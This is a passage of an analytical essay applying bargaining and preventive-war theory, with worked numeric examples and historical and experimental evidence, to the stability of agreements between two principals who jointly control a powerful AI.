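Fearon's peaceful result fails if p is not continuous. His example is two states separated by a river. Each can defend itself well while it holds its own bank, but if it loses any of that bank, the other side can overrun it.

Suppose A and B control the AI equally, but B would win a contest with probability 0.7 because it is better at using its share. A contest is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to B, and its half share is worth only 5, so B wants more. But any share above one half would make B certain to win next year. If A conceded even a small amount, it would keep about 0.5 this year and could expect nothing afterwards. A contest now is worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 to A, so A fights. Both would do better with a permanent 65–35 split, worth 6.5 to B and 3.5 to A, but B can't credibly promise to stop at 65.

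A jump isn't enough to cause a conflict, because one side also has to be dissatisfied. If B's chance of winning at the even split were 0.5, a contest would be worth only 4 to it, so B would accept the split rather than fight. The danger is greatest when B's strength has outgrown its share.

Much the same happens when control comes in indivisible units, such as board seats. With p(x) = x and an even split, A will give up 0.01 but will fight over 0.05. If 0.05 is the smallest possible step, B would rather keep its half than fight, so A doesn't lose control through a series of small concessions. With b = 0.5, though, if B starts with only 0.2, it prefers fighting to keeping that share. If the next step up is 0.45, A prefers fighting to granting it. Large steps therefore protect A if B prefers its current share to fighting, but otherwise cause a conflict.

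The size of jump needed to cause a fight is less clear. In Fearon's model any jump is enough if the parties are sufficiently patient. Powell objects that this result "is not robust", because very patient parties hardly notice a one-time cost. Powell finds that if conflict instead destroys a fraction d of the benefits every year, only a jump of at least d / (1 − d) is sure to cause a fight, the same threshold as for very patient parties facing a rising rival. With d = 0.2 the threshold is 0.25, which is a large jump for one mountain ridge to produce.

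Powell's own appendix weakens this objection, however. The higher figure applies when A makes the proposals, because A then keeps the surplus and can absorb some bad news. If B is dissatisfied and can set the terms, any jump can still break the bargain between patient parties, even when the costs of conflict are permanent. For a shared AI that B runs day to day, Fearon's version therefore deserves more weight than Powell's main text suggests.

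### Possible jumps in a shared AI

A goal weight can change gradually, for example from 0.50 to 0.51, but other parts of the agreement can't. Suppose the project's charter lets two thirds of the votes change the AI's goals. A can block any change while it holds slightly more than a third of the votes, but if it loses one more percentage point, B can rewrite everything, including the voting rule.

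The AI's model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, may be a bigger problem. They are unrelated to goal weights. A principal with a full copy and enough chips can run and retrain the system without anyone's permission. If B could previously only send requests to the AI, getting a copy would immediately improve its position, and A could never be sure that B had deleted it.

Control over training successors could matter even more. Whoever trains a new model largely decides whose interests it will serve. If that model makes the current one obsolete within a year, A's half weight in the current system would protect A for a year at most.

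These are guesses about where jumps might lie, but even a false belief in a jump may be enough to cause trouble. Fearon also mentions that people may think in thresholds, expecting to have a chance with what they hold now and to be crushed if they concede any more. Few people know where the thresholds for AI are, so such beliefs could easily form.

A shared AI has one advantage over territory. In Fearon's model, the same share determines both a party's benefits and its power, but an AI's principals could try to separate the two. In the example with the even split, they could raise B's goal weight to 0.65 and leave control over copying and retraining unchanged. B would get the 6.5 it wants without crossing the threshold. This works only if the extra benefits don't make B stronger. More help with drug discovery might be safe, but more help with chip design probably wouldn't be.

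### When the AI moves the weights itself

Goal weights might also shift without any new demand. Critch and Russell found that fixed weights are not the best arrangement for principals with different beliefs, and they give a rule for how the weights should change. To illustrate the rule, suppose two principals, A and B, have a robot that will divide a cake, and they must instruct it before anyone has seen the cake. Each principal values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. A is 90% sure that the cake will be green, and B is 90% sure that it will be red.

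Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. Suppose they instead tell the robot to give A the whole cake if it is green and B the whole cake if it is red. Each expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement, which is in effect a bet on the colour, even though neither cares about the colour itself. Critch and Russell prove that no robot with fixed weights can give both of them 27.

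Their theorem covers any number of decisions and observations. An efficient agent, meaning one that could not do better for one principal without doing worse for another, judges each action by each principal's own beliefs. It also multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability that the principal assigned to what the agent has since observed. If A and B start at 0.5 each and the cake is red, A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Rescaled to add up to 1, these are 0.1 and 0.9. Critch had already derived the same rule in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017).

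Smaller disagreements add up quickly. If ten events happen in a row, and B gave each a probability of 0.6 while A gave each 0.4, A's weight falls from one half to less than 2%. The principal whose engineers run the AI may well be better at predicting what it will encounter. The party with the most technical control would then also gain the most weight, under a rule that both sides accepted because each expected to win.

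Once the cake turns out to be red, A gets nothing and has every reason to leave. Critch and Russell recognise this problem and suggest that contracts which make such bets explicit could help the parties reach agreement, but only if the principals still honour the deal once they know who has won. They leave to future work the case in which principals keep some active control over the system and could therefore break the deal.

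A smaller bet might survive. Suppose that either principal could get a benefit of 10 by walking out after seeing the cake, and that a quarter of a cake is worth 10 and three quarters 25. They could agree that the winner gets three quarters and the loser one quarter. Each would expect 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5, which is less than 27 but better than 20. Principals who don't trust each other could also keep the weights fixed and accept the loss.

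### Reforms that nobody dares to begin

Fear of later changes can also stop a first change that everyone would like. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2012) gives the example of an elite that rules through an absolute monarchy. Both the elite and the middle class would prefer a constitutional monarchy. But a constitution would give the middle class enough power to go on to full democracy, which is the worst outcome for the elite, so the elite keeps the absolute monarchy.

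Suppose the elite gets 5 a year from absolute monarchy, 7 from constitutional monarchy and 2 from democracy. With δ = 0.9, refusing to reform is worth 50. Reforming brings 7 this year and 2 a year after that, which is worth 7 + 18 = 25. The elite would accept the reform only if δ were below 0.4, so patience again blocks the deal. If something reliably prevented the later move to democracy, reform would be worth 70 and the elite would accept it.

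Schwarz and Sonin use similar reasoning to explain why Louis XVI and Nicholas II made so few concessions before the French and Russian revolutions. Each could expect any concession to strengthen the opposition and bring further demands. Both still lost their thrones and their lives, so their refusals are poor evidence that standing firm works.

A might behave like the elite. Suppose letting B's engineers retrain the shared AI would make it much more useful to both principals, but would also teach B how to manage without A. A may then refuse, and the project could continue for years with a system that both of them know how to improve. B might therefore benefit from a firm limit on what it could do after the retraining, because without one A won't allow the retraining at all.

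## Not knowing whom the AI will strengthen

So far A and B have both known that B will gain the most from the shared AI. But principals who sign an agreement before the AI exists may not know which of them it will favour. For example, one may have better engineers and the other more chips, and it may not yet be clear which will matter more. This uncertainty can hold a bargain together, because neither side has a clear reason to leave, but news about which side the AI will favour could give one of them a reason.

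### Insuring each other

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the United States and China each think they have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. They could instead agree to take 5,000 each.

If every unit is worth the same, an even chance of 1 or 10,000 units averages about 5,000, and the deal adds nothing. Forethought assumes that each tenfold increase in resources is worth as much as the last. Going from 1 to 100 is then worth as much as going from 100 to 10,000, so the gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed 100. The deal guarantees 5,000, which is fifty times as many units. It acts as mutual insurance, and it benefits both sides even when they agree on the odds, unlike the bets that Critch and Russell would build into a shared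 agent.

The even split suits both powers as long as each thinks its chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range, they could agree only on an uneven split, and they would gain less from it. At even odds, the two sides' gambles are together worth 200 guaranteed units, so a deal to divide 10,000 units adds 9,800. If one side has a 99% chance of winning, its gamble alone is worth about 9,100, so a deal adds less than 900. Waiting for better information therefore reduces the expected gain from a deal, which is Forethought's reason for signing early.

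The same limits show how long the deal could last without enforcement. A power that breaks the deal to race is taking the gamble again, which on these values makes sense only if it puts its chance of winning above 92%. Once one side is that confident, the prospect of sanctions and a damaged reputation probably won't deter it. Forethought is unsure whether anyone could enforce such a deal, but is more hopeful than not.

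### Agreeing before a leader emerges

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan made a more general argument of this kind in *The Reason of Rules*. They judged political rules by whether everyone could have agreed to them. People choosing a rule often can't tell how it will affect them, which Brennan and Buchanan called the veil of uncertainty. This makes agreement much easier, though the standard sounds naïve, as Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals* admits.

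Buchanan's standard example, according to Econlib, is liability for accidents. People know a lot about themselves, but not whether they will cause an accident or be hurt in one, so almost everyone could accept the same rule. Buchanan relied on this real uncertainty, whereas the philosopher John Rawls had asked people to imagine that they did not know their place in society.

Brennan and Buchanan thought that this uncertainty grows as rules become more general and last longer. A dairy farmer who would fight a cut in milk subsidies might accept a rule against all price controls. In the same way, A and B might find it easier to agree that neither may retrain the AI alone than to agree on who gets the chips next month. But uncertainty helps less if one of them already has a good idea of who will gain. It also explains only why people accept a rule, and it is harder to explain why they keep to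 it later. An accident victim can ask a court to enforce an agreement, but A and B may have no court to turn to.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the idea to AI in the book *Superintelligence*. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 28*, he argues that collaboration should start early, while nobody knows who will benefit most from it, though few people think the project is important at that stage. Bostrom suggests starting with a "common good principle" that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. One reader in the group objected that everyone would support this beforehand and that whoever took the lead would then refuse to share. That seems right about a principle that people can endorse without giving anything up, but a deal that gave A its own chips and engineers from the start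 would be harder to take back.

Bostrom also points out a weakness in the case for insurance. People today benefit less and less from extra resources, partly because they lack the time to enjoy them. If resources could buy more time, a very large share of them might be worth gambling for.

### How sure A must be before it leaves

Suppose A and B are very patient and a conflict would destroy 0.2 of each year's benefits. Each would now win a conflict with probability 0.5. Next year the AI will raise one side's probability to 0.9 and lower the other's to 0.1, but nobody knows which side it will favour. Let q be the probability that it favours B.

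A fight today is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 a year to A. If A waits and the AI favours B, B will be able to secure 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which leaves at most 0.28 for A. If it favours A, B will be able to secure only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, which leaves up to 0.92. A stays as long as

0.28q + 0.92(1 − q) ≥ 0.4

This holds until q reaches about 0.81, when B's chance of prevailing is expected to rise by 0.81 × 0.4 − 0.19 × 0.4, or about 0.25. Powell derived the same limit for a shift that is sure to happen when both parties are very patient, so uncertainty helps here simply by making the expected shift smaller.

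The threshold of 0.81 assumes that A will keep the whole surplus later. If A and B will split it evenly, A leaves once q passes 0.66, and if B will take it all, A leaves once q passes 0.5. As before, leaving makes sense for A only if it stops B's rise.

Suppose that A and B learn about q from a series of tests, each of which correctly identifies the side the AI will strengthen 70% of the time. One result in B's favour raises q from 0.5 to 0.7, and A stays. A second raises it to about 0.84, and A leaves, although its chance in a fight is still one half. If A had waited for the shift, a fight would have been worth only 0.08 to it, and it would have accepted almost any terms. The danger lies between the first clear signs and the shift. A would have no time to act if a breakthrough revealed the winner and changed the odds on the same day, but it would have plenty if the AI took two years to turn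 good test results into power.

Some evidence from wars suggests that uncertainty makes conflict less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states know which power shifts are coming and instead has them estimate the shifts from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than older models predict, and tests on wars between states support the model. *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict*, a doctoral dissertation, measures how uncertain states were about their future military power and finds that large expected shifts raise the risk of war less when that uncertainty is greater. A can't learn from either result how much uncertainty is enough, and AI could change the odds faster than the economic and military growth behind most of the data.

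### News that ends an agreement

*Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) studies agreements that favour one side when no one knows which, and either side can quit at any time. Suppose the favoured principal will get 100 a year on average and the other nothing, while each could get 40 alone. Each principal stays only if it thinks it has at least a 40% chance of being favoured, so the agreement starts only if q, the probability that A is favoured, is between 0.4 and 0.6. The first payment reveals who is favoured, and the other side leaves. In this model, every such agreement eventually ends.

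Bowen and colleagues have in mind the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which was set up in 1995 as a final court for trade disputes. Its founding agreement said little about when countries could use certain protective tariffs. An early ruling against the United States became an informal precedent that later rulings followed, and in 2019 the United States disabled the court.

The parties can also learn from the absence of news. If A's successes would come within months and B's would take years, a first year without any successes suggests that the agreement favours B. A may then leave before anything has visibly gone wrong.

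Bowen and colleagues' model is harsher than it needs to be for a shared AI, because the favoured side can't pay the other to stay. Together the two get 100 and apart they get 80, so B could give A more than 40 and still do better than if they separated. As before, this depends on whether A could rely on the payments continuing. Power doesn't shift in the model, so B would not gain new strength that let it cut them.

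Each side may also hide what it learns. If B discovers that the AI will favour it, B does best to keep quiet until the shift is complete. The dissertation on power shifts describes how a rising state can stall negotiations while it grows stronger, because its rival can't tell deliberate delays from unavoidable ones. B could likewise blame a late audit on a software fault, which would sometimes be the real cause. A has reason to hide any plan to leave, because B might lock it out of the system if it found out.

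Some discoveries are harmless, however. Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, ask whether accepting an offer shows weakness and so invites further demands. Suppose B has an even chance of winning a fight, and A's cost of fighting is either 0.05 or 0.2. If B thinks the higher cost is likely enough, it demands 0.7, which A accepts only if its cost is 0.2. If A accepts, B learns that A is weak, but 0.7 was already the most that a weak A would accept, so B has no reason to reopen the deal. B does keep raising its demands in Gieczewski's model, where acceptance never reveals A's exact limit. News about who will be strong next year is more dangerous because it changes what A should expect from staying.

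### Suspecting a programme that does not exist

The likely winner may also depend on what B does in secret. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from decisions to invest in arms, whereas most theories of preventive war treat such shifts as happening on their own, like economic growth. If a rival can see the investment, the threat of a preventive attack deters it and peace lasts. If the rival can't see it, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

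An example simpler than their model shows the logic. B can secretly build a separate AI at a cost of 0.2 a year. If A stays, B's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the two then split the surplus evenly. If A leaves in time, B's chance stays at 0.5 and B has wasted its money. As before, a conflict destroys 0.2 of the benefits.

| | A stays | A leaves |
|---|---|---|
| B builds nothing | A 0.50, B 0.50 | A 0.40, B 0.40 |
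| B builds in secret | A 0.18, B 0.62 | A 0.40, B 0.20 |

If A could see what B was doing, it would leave as soon as B started building. B would then get 0.20 instead of 0.50, so it wouldn't build, and A would stay. Without that information, A can't settle on always staying or always leaving. B would build if A always stayed, and would save its money if A always left, in which case A would be leaving for no reason. In the only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change alone, B builds with a probability of about 0.31 and A leaves with a probability of about 0.38.

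B has built nothing in about 69% of the cases where A leaves. If a conflict destroyed only a tenth of the benefits, that figure would rise to 86%, and A would also leave more often. Debs and Monteiro reach the same conclusion: the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against rivals that are not arming. The threat of war deters most secret programmes, so most of the remaining suspicion falls on states that have none.

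They interpret the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 this way. The United States feared that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction, attacked without conclusive evidence, and found no active programme. On this reading, even rational leaders could have made the mistake, because the United States could not safely rule out a hidden programme. A single case chosen to illustrate a theory is weak support for it, and the United States had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam Hussein. The problem would probably be worse with AI, because a company can train a separate model on chips it also has legitimate reasons to own.

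### When learning prolongs the conflict

*Information, Commitment, and War* (Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba, 2011) shows that when uncertainty and shifting power occur together, a war can continue even after both sides have learned how strong they are. In the model, fighting can convince one side that its opponent will grow unacceptably strong if the war stops, which gives that side more reason to continue. Its war aims expand as it becomes more confident of this, and a settlement can become less likely the longer the war lasts.

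Suppose A sues B because it suspects that B has copied the AI, and B's documents show that B could soon manage without A. A might have been willing to settle for money at first, but after reading the documents it might accept nothing less than a court order that stops B from using the system. Wolford and colleagues also conclude that the patterns found in models with only uncertainty or only shifting power should appear only when the other problem is absent. It is therefore risky to rely on Fey and colleagues' reassuring result when B is also about to become stronger.

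### What monitoring would reveal

Monitoring a shared AI could reassure A or help it judge when to leave, depending on what A learns. A log that shows whether B has copied the system addresses the problem Debs and Monteiro describe. B knows that A would see the copying, so B has less reason to do it and A has less reason to suspect it. A chart that shows B's engineers learning faster than A's is more dangerous, because B may be unable to stop them learning, and the chart would then move q towards 0.81 without deterring anything.

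Evidence of compliance can be hard to separate from evidence of relative gains, because the same usage log could show both that B has followed the rules and that B is getting far more out of the AI. If the verification technology were good enough, the principals could have an inspector report only whether anyone had broken a rule. They could also compare their gains less often. Bowen and colleagues find that slow judgments are best when outsiders benefit enough from an agreement's survival, although the parties themselves would rather have their payments sooner. But A's staff would still see much of what went on, and if official reports didn't mention who was ahead, they might assume the worst.

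Even the log of copies reassures A only if A can act on it in time. If B could copy the system in an afternoon and lock A out by evening, A would have too little time to respond to what the log showed.

Early warning can also help the parties save the bargain. Suppose the tests show that the AI will almost certainly favour B, and B gives A enough chips to cut the coming shift from 0.4 to 0.2. The shift is then below the limit of 0.25, so the bargain can survive even if both are certain that B will gain. This removes the problem, which keeping A ignorant would only have delayed. But B has to hand over the chips before A's doubts pass the threshold, and B may prefer to hide the results and hope the doubts stay below it.

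### Agreements that reopen once gains are known

The principals could instead agree in advance to reopen the terms. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, models states that don't know how an agreement will divide the gains but learn from experience with it. Koremenos finds that the more uncertain the division is, the more likely states are to want a limited duration and a chance to renegotiate. They are less likely to want these terms when there is more noise, or variation in outcomes unrelated to the agreement, because experience is then a poor guide. For example, a bad year for A might reflect a chip shortage rather than unfair terms.

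*Contracting around International Uncertainty*, a later study by Koremenos, treats a fixed end date in an agreement as insurance against events that nobody can control. It predicts that states will set end dates more often when uncertainty is high and when they dislike risk, and less often when renegotiating is burdensome. A random sample of agreements from the four main areas of international relations strongly supported these predictions.

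The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 resembles the problem of a shared AI because each exporter's quota also determined its voting weight. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African producers were growing fast and wanted terms that could change. They were all able to sign because the agreement had a limited duration.

This advice seems to contradict Brennan and Buchanan, who expected people to agree more easily on rules that last. They can both be right, because people may accept a long rule when they can't tell who will win under it, or a short one because it limits how much the loser can lose. For a shared AI, much depends on whether anyone can enforce the long rule. In the example with an unknown winner, a permanent even split would give each side 0.5. If the terms reopen after the shift and the two sides divide the surplus evenly, the winner gets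 0.82 and the loser 0.18, so the average is the same but neither side is insured against losing. Without enforcement, however, a winner that could secure 0.72 by fighting would not keep to 0.5 anyway, so the end date removes no protection the loser could have relied on.

Forethought raises the same objection to agreements with an end date, and adds that the parties may race for a strong position before talks reopen, which could undo the original deal. It still sees some value in such agreements and cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after thirty years partly because its signatories didn't know what Antarctica's resources would be worth to them.

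The expiry date also matters. If the terms expire before A and B have seen any test results, they negotiate again with neither side ahead. If the terms expire after the shift, A gets poor terms but has little to gain from a fight. The worst time is in between, when A has seen the second bad result, still has even odds in a fight, and no longer has to break an agreement to start one.

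## Whether declining powers strike first

So far, the argument that A might attack or leave before B grows stronger rests mainly on models and a few well-known wars. Political scientists have also looked for the pattern across several centuries, and they disagree about which side usually starts the fighting. Some expect the rising power to attack because it wants more than it has, while others expect the declining power to attack because it fears what comes next. Most of the evidence suggests that declining powers usually don't attack, but that they are more tempted to when a rival is about to gain power suddenly, such as by building a nuclear weapon.

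### An impatient riser or a fearful decliner

In power transition theory, which A.F.K. Organski introduced in the 1950s, the danger comes from the rising power. The dominant state has built an international order that suits it. A rising state has reason to fight over that order only if it dislikes its place in it, and it may then fight to change the order once the two states are close to equal in power. The theory's followers usually take "close to equal" to mean that the rising state has 80% of the dominant state's power.

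DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020), in *Roundtable XII-2*, discuss a book by Steve Chan that criticises this theory. In it, Jack Levy traces how the theory's followers have changed their view of when war comes. Organski, drawing on a few cases from the 1930s, expected the rising state to attack before it overtook the dominant one. He and Jacek Kugler later concluded that the attack came afterwards. By 2000, others in the same school reported that the risk of war rises before the rising state overtakes the dominant one and falls after it does. Levy finds an early attack hard to explain, since the rising state would probably lose and could get better terms by waiting.

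Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) predicts the opposite, that major wars come from dominant military powers that expect a deep decline and would rather fight while they are still ahead. Copeland expects this more often when there are only two great powers, for two reasons that Levy gives in *Preventive War*. With several great powers, a declining state can look for allies, and a state that exhausts itself fighting one rival becomes vulnerable to the others. By the same reasoning, A might be more tempted to act against a partner if it has only one than if it has five.

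Levy also argues that an attack is more likely when the shift looks large, fast and permanent and the declining state expects its rival to exploit it. In the mid-1930s British leaders thought Germany's gains would be temporary, which Levy considers a critical reason they chose appeasement. Israel's leaders in 1956 thought another war with Egypt was inevitable, and they had failed to get arms from France or the United States to match Egypt's new ones. A principal with its own chips and engineers would be in a better position than Israel was, because it could respond to B's rise without attacking.

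The two theories are compatible. Levy treats them as two routes to war, and Fearon's model of bargaining over control allows for both. It can also be hard to tell from the historical record which route led to a given war. German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to stop Russia's rise, but they insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that Russia would get the blame. A list of who attacked whom can therefore misidentify the side that sought the war.

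### Twelve wars in sixteen rivalries

The best-known number in this debate is the political scientist Graham Allison's count of sixteen rivalries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, twelve of which ended in war. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists the rivalries, which come from the past five hundred years. Allison named the danger the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens.

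That count includes attacks by either side. In the 1520s France was the ruling power, and its king, Francis I, pushed his allies to invade lands held by the rising Habsburgs. In the next case the Ottomans, the rising power, invaded Hungary and went on to besiege Vienna. Sweden was also rising when it landed an army in Germany in 1630, but its king argued that the Habsburgs were about to threaten Sweden from the Baltic coast, where they planned to build a fleet. The Habsburg general behind the fleet saw it as a defence against Sweden, so each side could think of the other as the one getting stronger.

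The cases also overlap. After the Habsburgs defeated Francis, he asked the Ottomans for an alliance, so the first two wars were connected. The Habsburgs count as the rising power in one and the ruling power in the other. The Ottoman case includes wars from 1526 to 1699, and two neighbouring empires would probably fight at some point in 173 years whatever happened to their relative strength.

According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, Allison's team looked for cases where historians had identified competition between a major rising power and a ruling one. The team used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle differences between accounts, and gave "rise" and "rule" their conventional meanings. This method tends to find dramatic rivalries, because historians may never have described two states as competitors if one quietly made room for a stronger neighbour. In *The "Thucydides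 Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, Hanania objects to the selection of cases, the unclear definitions, and the neglect of other causes of war.

Allison concedes that the data set is too small for statistics. Even if the sixteen rivalries were independent and chosen at random, the twelve that ended in war would be compatible with a true rate of war from about 48% to 93%. The rivalries are neither, so the real uncertainty is greater.

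Chan goes further than most critics and accepts only one clear power transition in history, when the United States peacefully overtook Britain. Chan also lists many wars between great powers that had nothing to do with a transition. Levy agrees that a transition is neither necessary nor sufficient for war, but replies that one could still make war much more likely.

Levy also argues that the American case fits power transition theory, because the United States was content with the order Britain had built and only wanted more of its benefits. That may be right, but it is hard to check because no measure of a state's contentment has won general acceptance. Researchers have tried comparing a state's alliances with those of the dominant power, and looking at what it pays to borrow money. Without an accepted measure, they can too easily decide afterwards that a state that rose peacefully must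 have been content.

### Counting wars and counting declines

Starting from a full list of wars is less selective. In *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, Lindley (2006) estimates that 29% of the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997, or about 23, were preemptive or preventive. The estimate ranges from 19% to 33% depending on how the wars are coded.

Lindley's method is crude because it puts a war in this group mainly when a state content with the status quo attacked one that wanted to change it, without checking whether power was shifting between them. The attackers had less than half the power of the states they attacked, which suggests that the group includes many wars that weren't preventive. Copeland's theory is about dominant powers, and Levy thinks that weaker states rarely start preventive wars against stronger ones whose lead is growing, with Japan's attack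 on the United States in 1941 as an important exception.

Preemptive wars seem to be very rare. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter found only three among the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and the Six-Day War of 1967. This supports Fearon's doubt that the advantage of striking first often causes wars by itself.

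Both studies start from wars that happened, but A's partners would want to know what share of shifts in power led to war. There is no agreed count of those shifts. If the period contained 100 serious ones, Lindley's 23 wars would mean that about a quarter ended in an attack, but if it contained 1,000, only about 2% did.

Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, found that the preventive motive was common but had no consistent effect on the probability of war. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, argued that a test needs a measure of what leaders expected, so they built a model that predicts each state's future power. Unlike Lemke, they found that as a state's expected chance of winning a future war rises, the other state becomes more likely to start a war against it.

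Bell and Johnson's result probably deserves more weight because their measure is closer to what Fearon and Powell had in mind. But war can become more likely and still be very unlikely. If two states had a one in a thousand chance of fighting in a given year, doubling that chance would still leave a 998 in a thousand chance of peace.

Lemke's result doesn't count heavily against the theory, for two reasons. The first is that general statistics miss many of the changes that have frightened leaders most. The power index that Lindley uses, which is standard in this research, combines population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. Japan went to war with Russia in 1904 partly because Russia was about to finish the Trans-Siberian Railway, and Israel feared a single Czech arms sale to Egypt in 1955. Levy points out that such sudden changes hardly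 show up in these figures. A much better AI model would hardly show up either. Measuring shifts in power this poorly usually makes their effect on war look smaller than it is.

The other reason is that Powell's model predicts a fight only when the shift is larger than a threshold. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) describes large, rapid shifts caused by economic growth as exceedingly rare. If most of the shifts in the data are too small to break a bargain, a study of all of them should find little effect even if the theory is correct.

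For *Graceful Decline?* (2011), Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent looked for every case since 1870 in which a great power dropped in the ranking by economic output, and found eighteen. In eleven to fifteen of these, depending on how strictly one defines retrenchment, the declining power retrenched by cutting its spending or foreign commitments, or by relying more on allies. Because the study didn't start from wars or famous rivalries, it is a better guide than Allison's count to what a declining power normally does. It is still a limited guide to what A would do, because slipping one place in an economic ranking is much less alarming than learning that a partner may soon be able to manage without you.

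Lebow's *The Past and Future of War* rejects the whole approach. In Lebow's data on wars since 1648, rising and dominant powers fought for standing (their rank in the eyes of others) far more often than for security or material gain. Lebow finds no support for power transition theory or for rationalist theories such as Fearon's and Powell's. These findings depend heavily on how one classifies motives. A leader who fears decline may well talk about honour, and a loss of standing can also weaken a state in its next negotiation. But if Lebow is even partly right, A might resist a deal that made it the junior partner, even if the deal left it better off.

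### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes come closest to the case that worries people about AI, in which one side attacks the other's capability before it is ready. Levy gives the nuclear threshold as the clearest example of a limited shift in power that can provoke an attack. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007. The United States debated a strike on North Korea's nuclear facilities in 1994 but did not carry one out.

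In June 2025 Israel attacked nuclear and military sites in Iran, and the United States then bombed three of the nuclear sites. Both governments said they were keeping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. After the bombing, international inspectors could no longer verify where Iran's highly enriched uranium was.

That uncertainty matters because, as Levy explains, a limited strike makes sense only if it does enough damage. If the target can rebuild within a few years, the attacker gains little time and still risks retaliation. An AI programme would be an awkward target. Destroying a data centre could deprive B of months or years of computing, but B might have copies of the model elsewhere.

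In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied attacks on nuclear facilities from 1941 to 2000, as well as cases where a state seriously considered attacking. Attacks were more likely when the two states had fought before, when their foreign policy interests were very different, and when the state building the weapon was highly autocratic. States seem to worry about who is getting stronger as well as by how much. Principals friendly enough to share an AI may therefore be less likely to attack each other than this record suggests, although the United States and China would still have many reasons to distrust each other.

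The choice of targets also suggests that opportunity mattered as much as fear. The Soviet Union and China were far more powerful than Iraq or Syria, and their nuclear weapons changed the world much more, but the United States attacked neither to stop it from getting the bomb. In 1981, 2007 and 2025, the attackers could expect to do serious damage and withstand the consequences. A weak principal has the most to fear when a strong one is pulling ahead, but it may have no useful way to strike.

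### Shifting power in a laboratory

Historical cases differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of how much the parties care about the future. Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future*, ran an experiment to test this. In each round, B offers A a share of a prize worth 1. If A accepts, they divide it and may go on to another round. If A rejects the offer, each pays 0.2, and a lottery decides who gets the whole prize in every round from then on. B's chance of winning the lottery is 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 in all later ones. (In Tingley's article, A is the rising party.)

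After each round the computer either ended the game or let it continue. The probability of continuing was 0.3 in one version and 0.7 in the other, and it plays the part of the discount factor δ. When δ is 0.7, the game lasts 1 / (1 − 0.7) = 3.33 rounds on average, so rejecting the first offer is worth

0.7 × 3.33 − 0.2 = 2.13

to A. If A accepts, B will be strong enough from the second round on to leave A only 0.24 each time. Even if B gives A the entire first prize, accepting is worth only

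1 + 0.7 × 0.24 × 3.33 = 1.56

so A should reject every offer. When δ is 0.3, there is less of a future to lose. Rejecting is worth 0.8, and A should accept any first offer of about 0.73 or more. The power shift is the same in both versions, and only the chance of meeting again differs.

Thirty-six students played each version for money, in groups of twelve. Each student played every other member of the group, and then the cycle started again. The table gives the share of first-round offers that students in A's position rejected.

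| Offers | Cycle | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | First | 55% | 54% |
| All | Second | 51% | 63% |
| 0.7 or more | First | 24% | 43% |
| 0.7 or more | Second | 35% | 61% |

In the second cycle, students rejected more offers when the game was likely to continue, as the model predicts. The difference across all offers could fairly easily be due to chance (p = 0.08 on a one-sided test), but it is much clearer for offers of 0.7 or more (p < 0.01). These offers matter most because low ones are worth rejecting in both versions.

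The students' behaviour was still far from the theory's predictions. With δ at 0.7 they should have rejected every offer, but they accepted more than a third. With δ at 0.3 the two sides should always have reached a deal, but they failed about half the time, partly because students in B's position offered too little. Their average offer in the second cycle was 0.63, which A does better to reject. B can therefore lose a deal that is possible in the model just by misjudging how much A needs.

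Experience may make people behave more as the model predicts. In a separate test, students who had heard a lecture on repeated games were 9% more likely to reject the first offer than those who hadn't, but the margin of error included no effect.

Tingley did not vary the size of the power shift, so the results don't show whether larger shifts cause more fights. A second limitation is that fighting cost relatively less in the longer game. The two players' costs came to 28% of the expected total when δ was 0.3 but only 12% when it was 0.7. The model makes the same prediction if a fight instead destroys a fifth of the prize in every round, but Tingley did not test that version.

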